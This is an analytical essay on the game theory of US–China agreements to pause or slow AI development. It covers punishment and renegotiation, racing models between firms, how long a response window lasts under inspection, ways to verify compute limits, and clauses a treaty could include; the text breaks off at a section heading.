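So far, we have assumed that the wronged country responds to cheating by racing forever, which hurts both countries. But after cheating, a country could apologise and propose that both return to the pause. If it expects the wronged country to accept, the threat of racing forever won't deter it from cheating.

Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, look for punishments that survive this kind of bargaining. In their prisoner's dilemma example, each side gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if neither does. A side that defects alone gets 3 and leaves the other with −1. To punish a defection, they have the offender cooperate for a while as the wronged side defects. The wronged side then gets 3 a round instead of 2, so it doesn't want to cancel the punishment.

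The offender must be willing to accept its penance, and in this example one round is enough. A country that cheats gains 1 now and loses 3 in the next round, when it gets −1 instead of 2. A country that refuses the penance also gains 1 now and loses 3 in the next round, because the penance starts again. Either way, a patience of one third is enough, the same as for the threat to defect forever.

Penance requires more patience in other cases. If T = 5, C = 3 and R = 1, as before, and holding back alone is worth 0, the best penance lasts two rounds and requires a patience of 0.58, compared with 0.5 for endless racing. If patience is between 0.5 and 0.58, only a threat that the countries might later bargain away can sustain the agreement.

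In the AI version of this punishment, a country that broke out would have to stay paused until its rival had caught up and perhaps passed it. This would repair the damage to the rival as well as punish the cheat. But it would also make AI more capable, and so more dangerous for both countries, so they might prefer that the cheat hand over chips or money instead. The punishment would remain credible as long as the wronged side gained from it. However, a cheat with a decisive advantage would have no reason to accept any punishment.

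The possibility of renegotiation also makes lopsided agreements harder to sustain. Farrell and Maskin apply their test to two firms that collude to keep prices high. If the firms compete on price, the collusion survives only if each gets almost a third of the profits or more. When one firm has a tiny share, the other can punish it only by cutting its own prices, and would soon want to stop. A treaty that left one country with very little might be as hard to enforce.

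Thirty years later, Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found a mistake in the general proof and repaired it with slightly stricter conditions. The prisoner's dilemma example doesn't depend on the proof, since the arithmetic above is enough to establish it.

Threats that hurt both sides may be more credible than Farrell and Maskin thought. In *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, players make proposals to change course, and they can expect whoever makes one to end up worse off. For example, if an offer to forgive would lead to an outcome that is worse for the proposer and better for the side that refuses it, both might keep up a punishment that neither likes. Governments sometimes do this when each fears that asking for talks would look weak.

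### Two firms choosing how fast to go

The simple formulas ignore that the danger from AI depends on how far capability exceeds safety. Fudenberg and Koh (September 2026) model this in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, using two firms that care only about profit. They suggest in a footnote that the results might also apply to US–China competition, but they don't develop the idea.

At every moment each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. There is no danger while neither firm's capability is ahead of safety. Once the more advanced firm's capability passes safety, a disaster can happen at any time, and the risk may grow with the gap. Pausing doesn't remove the risk until safety catches up. A disaster ends both firms' profits forever.

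Until then, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's. Two firms are pacing if they advance exactly as fast as safety does.

The outcome depends on the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make endless racing worth as much to a firm as it is under the actual, possibly rising, risk. There are three regions:

- **Below (1 − g)(α − β), only racing is stable.** This cutoff is the extra profit growth that two firms get from racing together instead of pacing. If the hazard is lower, each firm prefers the joint race. It can also have it, because a firm that races alone faces the same danger as in a joint race and at worst an equally fast rival.
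- **Between that cutoff and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are stable.** Each firm prefers to pace if the other does, but racing remains the best reply to a rival that never slows down.
- **Above (1 − g)α, only pacing is stable.** Racing forever fails here because a leader gains by slowing down for a while, even against a rival that won't. It gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α but avoids a hazard that costs more.

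With α = 2 and β = 1, values Fudenberg and Koh use in their examples, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 if safety advances half as fast as a racing firm. If it advances nine-tenths as fast, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because the firms give up less growth by waiting for it.

In one example, safety advances at half speed and the effective hazard is 0.9. Pacing together and racing together are then both stable. Pacing together is worth 0.40 to each firm and racing together 0.345, measured against its current profit. A firm with a small lead can't bring about the better outcome just by slowing down, because it must also believe that its rival will pace once they are level. If it waits for the rival to catch up and the race then resumes, it gets only 0.340.

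The prospect of a race keeps the firms pacing. If one firm jumps ahead, its rival races until it catches up or, in another version, forever. If the hazard never rises above the upper cutoff, permanent pacing is stable exactly when each firm prefers it to a permanent joint race. Patience matters much less than in the first formula because the rival sees a breakout immediately and responds, so the firm that cheats never gets a year of unanswered advantage. Greater patience still helps if the danger grows as the race goes on.

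As β approaches α in these formulas, each firm's progress hurts its rival almost as much as it helps the firm itself. The firms then gain little from racing in step, so even a small hazard makes them prefer to pace. The lower cutoff falls towards zero while the upper cutoff stays the same, so intense rivals are more likely to need assurance than firms whose progress enlarges the whole market. That may be encouraging for the United States and China if they care about relative position, although the formulas don't cover a contest that one side can win outright.

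An agreement signed too late might also fail, even though the same terms would have held earlier. If capability is already well ahead of safety, waiting for safety to catch up means a long period of lost growth under continuing risk, so the firms keep racing. In the half-speed example, assuming that the risk is a constant 0.9 whenever capability is ahead, two equal firms will wait only if safety catches up in less than about an eighth of the time a racing firm needs to gain one unit of capability.

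In the last part of the paper, firms can hide their best models. Each model stays internal for a fixed lag before the firm deploys it and the rival sees it. A firm can race in secret for the length of the lag, and by the time the rival responds, the firm has a lead that the rival can't close. Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails whatever the lag, and above the upper one it holds even if the lag is long. Between them, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. The table gives the longest lag at which it survives for α = 2, β = 1, safety at half speed and a constant risk whenever capability is ahead of safety. A unit of time is again how long a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability.

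| Chance of disaster per unit of time | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
|---|---|
| below 39% | pacing fails even without a lag |
| 45% | 0.09 |
| 55% | 0.35 |
| 59% | 0.61 |
| 61% | 0.87 |
| 63% or more | any lag |

These firms are very impatient, since they value a profit one unit of time away at 5 percent of the same profit now, and the risks they face are enormous. The exact figures therefore can't guide a treaty. The more useful finding is that firms can keep holding back under greater secrecy when they fear a disaster more. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example to an outside evaluator who works inside the company.

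Security concerns make restraint under a treaty harder for governments than for the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a firm that cheats earns more than its rival but can't destroy it, and the rival can keep racing. But governments' concern for their citizens' lives makes restraint easier. Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits as the cost of a disaster, and they note that firms that cared about the harm to society would find pacing easier to sustain.

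### How much each side trusts the other

In *Racing to Ruin*, published by the economists Fudenberg and Koh in July 2026, a firm that stops can't start again, so stopping is more like a permanent ban than a pause. Each firm will want to stop at some point if its rival does too. The paper opens with a real example from January 2026, when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was willing to support a pause if every competitor joined. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce one.

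If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race can't go on forever, because a firm that stops knows its rival will see this and prefer to stop too. If each firm finds out slowly, the first to stop may fall behind for a long time, and racing until disaster becomes self-enforcing.

Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If trust is intermediate, the firms may either stop at once or race until disaster. If trust is high, two reasonable firms are very unlikely to race forever.

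At intermediate levels of trust, better monitoring doesn't always help. When detection is slow, a firm may as well stop at once, because waiting to see whether its rival stops would take too long. Somewhat faster detection shortens the wait enough that each firm holds out for proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops first. Immediate stopping becomes stable again only when detection is faster still. A modest inspection scheme could therefore lead two governments that trust each other a little to each wait for the other to stop first.

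## Set inspection and response so that secret development does not pay

Better inspection protects an agreement only if the country that learns of a breakout still has time to act and would want to. The response window runs from the start of the breakout until the rival's advantage becomes lasting. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* is the fullest published attempt to estimate how long that window stays open during a pause, how much inspection it requires, and when governments would stop paying for that inspection. The dates below are illustrations, not forecasts, as are the figures from Gan given earlier.

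### The payoffs and the order of moves

The payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. Gan derives them by assuming that each government values survival at 1 and control over the future at 4. Countries that pause together or race together each expect half of the control, and a country whose breakout goes unanswered gets all of it. A catastrophe, which destroys everything, has a probability of 10 percent if both countries pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Development lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

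| Outcome for one country | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| C: both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| T: it breaks out and its rival doesn't respond | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| R: both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| S: it keeps waiting while its rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

The game then runs as follows:

1. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, m. This is the average number of times a month that inspectors would find proof of a breakout if one were under way.
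2. The follower accepts or refuses. If it refuses, both race and get 1.0 each.
3. If it accepts, each country immediately pays 27 × m for the monitoring.
4. Each country pauses or secretly advances, without seeing what the other does.
5. If inspectors expose a breakout within the response window, the wronged country either restarts development or keeps waiting. Restarting gives both countries 1.0. Waiting leaves the cheat with 3.2 and the wronged country with 0.6, and so does a finding that comes too late.

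The endless punishments of repeated games play no part here, because the game covers only the decisions at a single review date.

### Would the wronged country restart?

By the time inspectors report a breakout, both countries have already paid for the monitoring, so the wronged country still faces the earlier choice between a payoff of 1.0 from restarting and 0.6 from waiting. Restarting wins back half of the control, which is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 after allowing for the 40 percent chance of catastrophe. It costs 0.6 more than waiting, and the extra 20 percentage points of risk to survival lower the payoff by another 0.2. The gain of 1.2 exceeds the total loss of 0.8, so the country would restart, and its threat to do so is credible.

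Whether the government would restart depends on how much it values control. If it valued control at 2.5 instead of 4, restarting would win back only 0.75, and it would rather wait. Its rival would still be tempted to break out, since that would be worth 2.0 against about 1.8 for pausing. Two moderately ambitious governments could therefore fail to deter each other, even though two more ambitious ones would succeed.

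### How much monitoring deters a breakout?

A country that breaks out gets a payoff of 3.2 if nobody finds out in time and 1.0 if inspectors do, while complying guarantees 2.5. Breaking out no longer has a higher expected payoff than complying once the chance of a timely finding reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent.

If findings arrive at random at a rate of m a month, the chance of at least one during a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). Setting this equal to 32 percent gives

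m = ln(2.2/1.5) / w = 0.383 / w.

With a 12-month window, inspectors need a rate of only 0.032 findings a month. At that rate, they would take 31 months on average to expose a breakout.

This standard is low, since an attempted breakout would still succeed 68 percent of the time. It deters a government that weighs costs and benefits as the model assumes, but not one that misjudges the odds or has a reason to cheat that the payoffs leave out. Cutting the success rate to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring.

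### How much would each country pay for it?

Each country gets 2.5 from a joint pause and 1.0 from a race, so neither will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring. At a cost of 27 for a rate of one finding per month, 1.5 buys at most 0.056 findings per month. Deterring secret development at the start of the pause costs 0.86, which leaves each country with 1.64. This is more than it would get from racing, so both sign.

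Even with the most monitoring that either country would pay for, inspectors have a 49 percent chance of catching in time a breakout that starts on the first day. If a legislature required better than even odds before ratifying the treaty, the two governments would not pay for enough monitoring to meet that requirement, although a weaker agreement would have deterred cheating.

Monitoring has to be intense enough to deter a breakout but not so burdensome that either side refuses to sign. It can meet both conditions only if 0.383/w is no more than 1.5/27, so the response window, w, must be at least 6.89 months. Gan calls this minimum the critical window.

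### Why the window shrinks during a pause

The follower in the model starts six months behind the leader. It advances through its own research and by learning what the leader has already discovered, which at the start supplies 81 percent of its progress. Once the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to learn from it and slows down as it closes the gap, so it needs 12 months to catch up.

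Meanwhile both countries double their stock of chips every six months, and Gan assumes that quadrupling computing power doubles research speed. A secret programme that begins in month 18 therefore starts from the same capability as one that begins on the first day, but with eight times the chips and about 2.8 times the research speed.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (findings a month) | Value to each country after paying for it |
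|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

After month 18.9, the catch-up time is below 6.89 months, and no level of monitoring both deters cheating and satisfies both governments. Inspectors could still deter a breakout in month 24, but each country would give up 1.8 to gain 1.5, so it would rather race.

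This can happen even if the visible gap between the two countries' best models is the same in month 24 as on the first day. A fixed inspection standard can fail in the same way. A treaty requirement that inspectors expose any breakout within a year would suit the start of the pause, but a breakout in month 12 would close the gap in 8.6 months. Inspectors who exposed it after ten months would meet the standard, but the gap would already have closed.

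### What moves the date

The cost of monitoring and the growth of computing power matter most. The table also varies how long after a finding the wronged country restarts.

| Cost of monitoring | No delay | One month's delay | Two months' delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the baseline | month 31.8 | month 30.6 | month 25.4 |
| Baseline | month 18.9 | month 14.8 | month 10.9 |
| Twice the baseline | no agreement | no agreement | no agreement |

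At the baseline cost, each month of delay shortens the agreement by about four months. The calculation stops applying to a 36-month pause at 31.8, because the scheduled restart would then come before a breakout could succeed. If chips doubled every three months instead of six, the baseline agreement would last only until month 10.9. A treaty that also limited how many chips each side could install would make the agreement last longer, but both countries would give up some ordinary uses of AI.

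The parties can also make cooperation more valuable by committing to the same safety research and having inspectors check that too. In Gan's simulation, this lowers the risk of catastrophe over a 36-month pause by about a third, from 2.3 to 1.6 percent. Applying the same proportional cut to the 10 percent risk in the payoffs raises the value of a joint pause from 2.5 to 2.6. The critical window drops to 5.44 months, and the agreement holds until month 25.5. The gain disappears if the extra inspections raise the cost of monitoring by more than 27 percent.

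Protecting the leader's secrets would also help. In the model, halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader adds 2.9 months to its initial catch-up time of 12 months, while halving the growth of its research capacity adds 1.3. Secrecy about methods may therefore delay the follower more than restrictions on chips, at least if the follower depends on the leader's discoveries as heavily as the model assumes.

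### Rivals who are nearly equal

Much of the 12-month window comes from the follower's dependence on the leader. If only 41 percent of the follower's initial progress came from the leader's discoveries, it would catch up in 7.6 months and the agreement would end after month 2.5. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring that follower would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and no agreement could start at the baseline price. At half that price an agreement could start, but by the model's formulas it would last only about five months.

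When countries have equal capability, one that breaks out of an agreement takes the lead at once, so an agreement can work only if a small lead does little harm. If a lead becomes decisive after nine months of full-speed progress, the agreement lasts until month 5.7. If it takes 12 months, the agreement lasts until month 12.4, and if it takes only six, no agreement can start.

Unequal prospects in a race can lengthen or shorten an agreement, depending on which country they favour. In the baseline, each country expects half of the control if both race. If the leader expected only 45 percent, the follower would gain more from a joint pause and the agreement would last until month 25.7. If the leader expected 60 percent, the follower would gain less from a joint pause while a successful breakout would still give it everything, and the agreement would end after month 2.9. This complicates the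 advice to protect a lead, because a wider lead gives the leader more time to respond but may also make the follower more inclined to cheat. Gan treats the two effects separately, so the model can't show which is stronger.

The leader may cheat too. The baseline gives the follower a fixed 12 months to respond, but the leader's secret programme would also speed up as its chips accumulate. With this speed-up included, and 12 months of full-speed progress treated as decisive, the agreement ends at month 12.4 instead of month 18.9.

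### Change what happens without a deal

The value of racing counts twice in this calculation because the countries race if talks fail and also if inspectors catch one of them cheating. The more dangerous a race would be, the more both countries will pay for monitoring and the worse it is to get caught.

| Chance of catastrophe if both race | Value of racing | Critical window | Agreement can last until |
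|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.30 | 10.3 months | about month 6 |
| 40% | 1.00 | 6.9 months | month 18.9 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 4.9 months | about month 28 |
| 55% | 0.55 | none, because nobody would restart | no agreement |

Only the 40 percent row comes from Gan. The other rows apply the same formulas to different risks, with dates interpolated between published catch-up times. At 50 percent risk, for instance, racing is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.8 = 0.7, and the critical window is ln(2.5/1.8) divided by 1.8/27, or about 4.9 months.

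The 53 percent threshold given earlier, past which nobody would restart, is the risk p of a joint race at which 2(1 − p) = 0.6 + (p − 0.2). This figure is also calculated from the formulas, not reported in the paper. The agreement is most durable just below the threshold, where it would last about 30 months, but just above it no amount of monitoring would make an agreement possible. A modest error in estimating how dangerous the other government thinks a race would be could therefore matter more than a large error in estimating the cost of inspectors.

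Cutting off the cheat's supply of chips, the milder response suggested earlier, could still work beyond that point. Suppose the risk from a joint race is 60 percent and the wronged country can stop the chips with little harm to itself. If the cutoff lowers the value of a breakout from 3.2 to 1.5, and both countries still expect failed talks to lead to a race, the critical window is about 6.8 months, almost the same as in the baseline. The 1.5 is an invented number.

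Gan obtains a similar result using the risks from the paper's simulation, which are much higher than those in the payoffs. In the simulation, a race from the start of the pause carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 2.3 percent for a 36-month pause that both sides keep. At first, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a later race less dangerous, and the leader's threat to respond becomes credible after 6.1 months. The agreement is self-enforcing only from then until month 10.4.

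A treaty signed in that world would need some other deterrent for its first six months. Lower danger doesn't make the agreement last either. When full-speed development carries a 25 percent risk and a race 28 percent, the threat to race is credible from the first day, but a pause gains so little that the agreement fails almost immediately. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts until month 5.3. In this model, agreements do best when governments strongly fear a race but would still run one.

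### What the model leaves out

The dates depend on the values of survival, control and monitoring, and no evidence establishes any of them. But changing the assumed length of rapid AI progress from 18 to 36 months hardly moves the baseline date.

Racing also remains an equilibrium after both countries have signed. If each expects the other to cheat, both will advance in secret, no matter how much they have spent on monitoring.

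Whether a breakout is worthwhile depends on what counts as a lasting advantage. Gan assumes that the leader loses its position once the follower passes the leader's frozen models. But if the follower breaks out on the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months, the follower in the simulation overtakes the leader and then slows down because it has nobody to learn from. The leader restarts with far more research capacity and still reaches the most advanced stage first, in month 39.6. The breakout is decisive only if the follower can use its temporary lead, for example to attack or to extract concessions.

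Inspectors in the model never raise a false alarm, and both governments accept every finding. The model also treats each review date separately. Gan notes that expecting to renew the agreement repeatedly could make governments more willing to comply, while disputed findings would make them less willing. This is a working paper by one economist, who used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code, and then checked the output. A reader can verify the payoffs and the 6.89-month window by hand, but the shrinking catch-up times depend on the simulation.

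### When inspection reveals too much

Monitoring costs only money in this model. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider that cost negligible next to the cost of weapons or war. They argue that the main obstacle is that inspectors learn things the inspected country needs to hide.

In their model, one country might arm and the other might inspect it. Inspections have to reveal enough to catch cheating quickly, but not so much that the inspecting country would gain more by exploiting what it learned, through an attack or an arms build-up, than by keeping the deal. If inspections revealed only whether a country was cheating, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. The inspected country could open up until cheating was sure to be noticed, and neither side would be militarily worse off than without an agreement. In practice, the least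 intrusive inspection that would reassure one side may be more than the other can safely allow.

Coe and Vaynman think this happened in Iraq, which had no weapons of mass destruction by 2003 and had suspended its programmes by 1996. Iraq still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Without those inspections, Washington could not be sure that the programmes had ended. They find the same difficulty in the arms races between the world wars and during the Cold War. Together with Iraq's, these races account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over the past two centuries, although they can't show the difficulty was decisive in each.

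Inspections must be more intrusive when the restricted item is small, quick to make or similar to civilian goods. They are also riskier for the inspected country when the site holds other secrets. Most of these conditions apply to AI. The same chips train models and serve ordinary customers, and a data centre may hold model weights, private data and military work. Knowing its exact layout would also help anyone planning to sabotage it. Coe and Vaynman also expect inspections to be safer for a country with a free press, where civilian firms own the sites, than for one whose government conceals more. By that reasoning, the same inspection rules might be riskier for China than for the United States.

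Suppose the follower learned enough from inspections to raise the value of its own breakout from 3.2 to 3.6. In Gan's formulas, the critical window would lengthen from 6.9 months to 9.9, and the agreement would end after about month 7 instead of month 18.9. Inspectors should therefore prefer methods that show whether a party is complying and reveal little else. A power meter outside a building may come close, because it doesn't read the data on the chips.

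### Can inspectors verify a compute limit today?

Koopmanschap and Barten divide inspection into watching the sites that countries declare, tracking newly made chips, and finding chips already hidden. They expect the first two to be manageable. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and only ASML makes the machines needed to print them, so inspectors could follow new chips from the factory or halt production. At a declared site, inspectors could switch off the power if they couldn't settle their doubts.

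Shutting sites down is a poor solution if countries want to keep using their existing models. If sites stay open, inspectors have to distinguish permitted inference, the running of finished models for customers, from prohibited training. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether an ordinary power meter could tell them apart. Chips that train a large model together alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. In simulated data, their method caught at least 96 percent of training runs whose operators weren't trying to hide them, with false alarms in 1 percent of cases.

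Kimpson and colleagues tested eight ways to hide training, and only extreme variation in the amount of work between exchanges defeated the method. At its strongest, this variation hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations. Over a whole day, the meter still caught at least 87 percent of such runs, and in small experiments the variation required 93 to 267 percent more computing power for the same result. However, the study had no measurements from a real data centre, and other workloads with a similar rhythm also set off the detector.

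*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) uses real measurements, but only from one NVIDIA H200 chip running a small model. A sensor on the chip's power cable recorded permitted work, and a detector learned from those recordings to flag anything different. Although the detector had no examples of training to learn from, it flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training under five kinds of disguise. When training alternated with permitted work, the detector caught all 188 training episodes, typically within three seconds.

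The test also showed that an operator could weaken the detector by running training while inspectors recorded the permitted work, because the detector then learned to treat training as normal. Adding 18 windows of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold made the detector miss one form of hidden training, with no sign that anything was wrong. Kimpson didn't test an operator who studied the detector and adjusted the disguise. Two earlier studies, which trained detectors on labelled examples of prohibited work, reached accuracies of 97 and 98 percent, but detection fell below 50 percent against some unfamiliar disguises.

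The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. That is too little data for a reliable rate, but if the same rate held for each of 100,000 chips, inspectors would face more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. They would have to ignore alarms on single chips and look for alarms on many chips at once, which could help an operator who trained on only a few.

Other tools are still mainly designs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a device that would record the traffic between a cluster of chips and the outside world, so that inspectors could check it later. Scher and Thiergart surveyed possible mechanisms in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). They described research on AI verification as nascent and warned that some of it will take a long time and must start early.

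Hidden sites are harder. The table uses Koopmanschap and Barten's estimates, which give each site's computing power as the equivalent number of NVIDIA H100 chips.

| Size of site | Power | How it looks from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | about 10 MW | Large cooling equipment, unusual on a building of its size |
| 1,000 H100s | about 1 MW | Cooling units like those on hospitals and hotels |
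| 100 H100s | about 0.1 MW | Fits in a 12-metre shipping container |

Satellites can find most sites of 10,000 H100s or more if nobody has tried to hide them. In one test, an automated classifier of satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think the largest would be difficult to hide. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Investigators could probably trace much of the rest, which might leave about a million unaccounted for. Sites may become harder to find, because better chips would fit the same computing power into smaller sites, and training methods that need less bandwidth would let developers spread it across many locations.

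How much a hidden site matters depends on what the treaty limits. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 10,000 of them running at a third of that speed would pass the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than four days. Inspectors would be unlikely to stop such a run before it ended. Catching up with the leader would take much longer, and the response window measures that time. In Gan's baseline, a 32 percent chance of finding the site within 12 months would deter the follower from building it. By month 24 the follower would catch up in 5.7 months, so inspectors would need the same chance of finding the site in less than half the time. Koopmanschap and Barten say that public information doesn't reveal what intelligence agencies can find, so outsiders can't tell whether the agencies' chances are that high.

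Before the response to a suspicious site can start, officials have to decide whether the evidence shows a breakout, persuade their leaders and perhaps confront the other government, which may say that the building is a hospital or that the alarm was false. If that took two months, the baseline agreement would last until month 10.9 instead of month 18.9, even if the inspectors did everything right.

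## Write terms that hold without an outside enforcer

Drafters can speed up the response to a suspicious site by settling in advance what counts as a breakout, who may investigate it and what the other side will do. They can't force a great power to comply, so a clause helps only if it changes what a country gains by signing, keeping its word or punishing a cheat. Most clauses that strengthen one of these incentives weaken another.

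| Clause | What it mainly helps | What it can weaken |
|---|---|---|
| Staged reciprocal steps | Participation | Compliance, as the last step approaches |
| Benefits timed to the country whose fallback is rising | Participation at later dates | Compliance, if nobody can take the benefits back |
| Caps on compute | Compliance | Participation by a country that gives up its lead |
| Mutual control over chips | Compliance and the threat to respond | Participation, because a rival gains leverage in other disputes |
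| Agreed responses to a breakout | The threat to respond | Participation, because each country authorises attacks on itself |
| Review dates and planned restarts | Participation at later dates | Compliance, as the date approaches |
| Exit conditions | Participation | Compliance |
| Promises about a winner's use of AI | Participation by the country behind | The leader's bargaining position |

Two proposals contain most of these clauses. Scher and colleagues propose halting progress towards superintelligence until researchers can build it safely, which might take decades. Plan A, released in July 2026, aims only to slow progress, because its writers think people can't stop superintelligence altogether, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. The announcement of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, superintelligence would arrive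 in 2030 without a deal, but the United States and China sign one in 2029 and let AI improve under a shared, rising limit. They pause development in 2035, when AI is about as capable as the most capable humans, and resume it in 2040.

### Start with small steps

Suppose each country loses 6 by making a concession and the other gains 10. (This section's numbers are invented unless they come from a named source.) If they swap concessions all at once, a country that takes the other's and gives nothing saves 6. If they swap in ten equal steps, a country that cheats at the first step saves only 0.6 and loses the nine remaining steps, which would have brought it a net 0.4 each, or 3.6 in total. Small steps let each government find out whether the other keeps its word while risking little.

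Like a pause with a fixed end date, the exchange can still unravel from the last step backward, unless that step gives each side a lasting benefit worth more than 0.6.

Scher and colleagues sketch a sequence of this kind. The two heads of state would first issue a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then exchange yearly confidential reports on their most consequential AI systems and give notice of large training runs. After that, they would negotiate caps and test ways to verify how chips are used, before bringing the full treaty into force.

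Some of these steps are harder to reverse than others. A government can stop sending reports, but it can't take back a list of data-centre locations, which its rival could use to plan an attack. Drafters should leave such disclosures until both countries have more to lose by quitting.

In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, said he now favours having the United States regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. Chinese developers rely heavily on American progress, so he expects them to slow down if American companies do. This reduces the disadvantage of going first but doesn't remove it, so the first step should be one that Washington can easily reverse. One rule on Kokotajlo's list, that companies use 80 percent of their computing power to serve customers and 20 percent for research, would probably qualify.

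### Pay the country that is gaining ground

A country whose fallback improves will leave a deal unless its share under the deal improves too, as the two-period example showed. Plan A would improve China's fallback every year. According to *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique by the research group Forethought, the United States holds 80 percent of the world's AI computing power before the deal and China holds 8 percent. By 2040 the shares are 35 and 20 percent. Companies must also publish their algorithms, so China would nearly catch up in methods as well.

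Forethought worries that China would then be much more likely to win a race if the deal collapsed. Washington might still sign if it received more of the benefits early, such as a larger share of the first new chips, and made concessions later. The draft treaty has no such schedule. Any amendment needs the consent of both the United States and China, so a country whose position has improved may have to threaten to leave to get better terms.

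The choice of benefits matters as much as the timing. If a country's share depended on how many chips it had, both countries would build more. If the leader shared algorithms by publishing them, it could never take them back. Access to models that run in the leader's own data centres supports compliance better, because the leader can withdraw it from a country that cheats.

### Cap compute, and perhaps chips too

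A cap on compute slows a breakout. Under the draft treaty, countries must declare any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips and open it to inspection. A hidden cluster of 16 H100s would take about a week to do a training run of 10²² FLOP, and roughly two years to reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

Better algorithms erode this protection. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. By the treaty's first review conference, three years in, a run at the limit could match one that takes 27 times as much compute today. The head of the treaty's technical body could tighten the caps immediately for 30 days, but keeping them tighter for longer would require both governments' approval. To enforce the draft's restrictions on research, the two governments would interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations.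 Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers might still develop a different approach to AI in secret.

The draft lets countries keep their chips and add new ones under monitoring. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might stretch a breakout to a decade or more, but Scher and colleagues want people to be able to keep using present-day AI.

Forethought estimates that under Plan A, computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the deal collapsed, a country could use all of it to have AI systems improve their own successors, a feedback loop that researchers call an intelligence explosion. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes this loop about five times as fast. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year before the growth would take about two weeks in 2033 and less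 than a day in 2040.

Forethought would rather ban new chips at first and let software improve slowly. The drawbacks are that large models with readable reasoning are probably safer than small models that reason in ways people can't follow, and that software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware. But countries that start with few chips can add more later, and they will be very reluctant to destroy chips once they have built trillions of dollars' worth. The compliance case for limiting chips seems strong because it preserves the response window.

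### Let each side switch off the other's chips

Hardware-enabled guarantees would build enforcement into the chips. Aarne and Petrie describe a version in which each AI chip comes with a small guarantee processor inside a tamper-resistant case. Under the mildest arrangement, the processor only provides evidence of what the chip has done, while a stricter one has it block any work that breaks the agreed rules. It can also require an operating licence, so that a country can stop its rival's chips by withholding approval. If someone tampers with the case, the device disables itself.

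Neither government would trust a device that its rival had designed alone. Aarne and Petrie cite the suspicion that America's National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They suggest giving each chip two processors, one from each bloc, and locking the device if the two disagree. Each bloc could also build the protective case for the other's chips, since it would want that case to be strong. Building the other's processor would not work the same way, because a bloc could hide a flaw in the licensing system and use it to restrict its rival's chips.

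Inspectors would also test a sample of finished devices. If they tested one in a thousand, a state that slipped 1,000 doctored devices into production would have a 63 percent chance of being caught at this stage. With ten devices the chance would be only 1 percent, and a single doctored device may be enough to steal a powerful model. Sampling therefore protects a cap on large training runs much better than it protects secrets.

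The monitoring technology isn't ready. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten post by a contributor to the plan, estimates that it is one to two years away. IFP, an American think tank, recommends building a first fully verifiable data centre.

### Would anyone press the switch?

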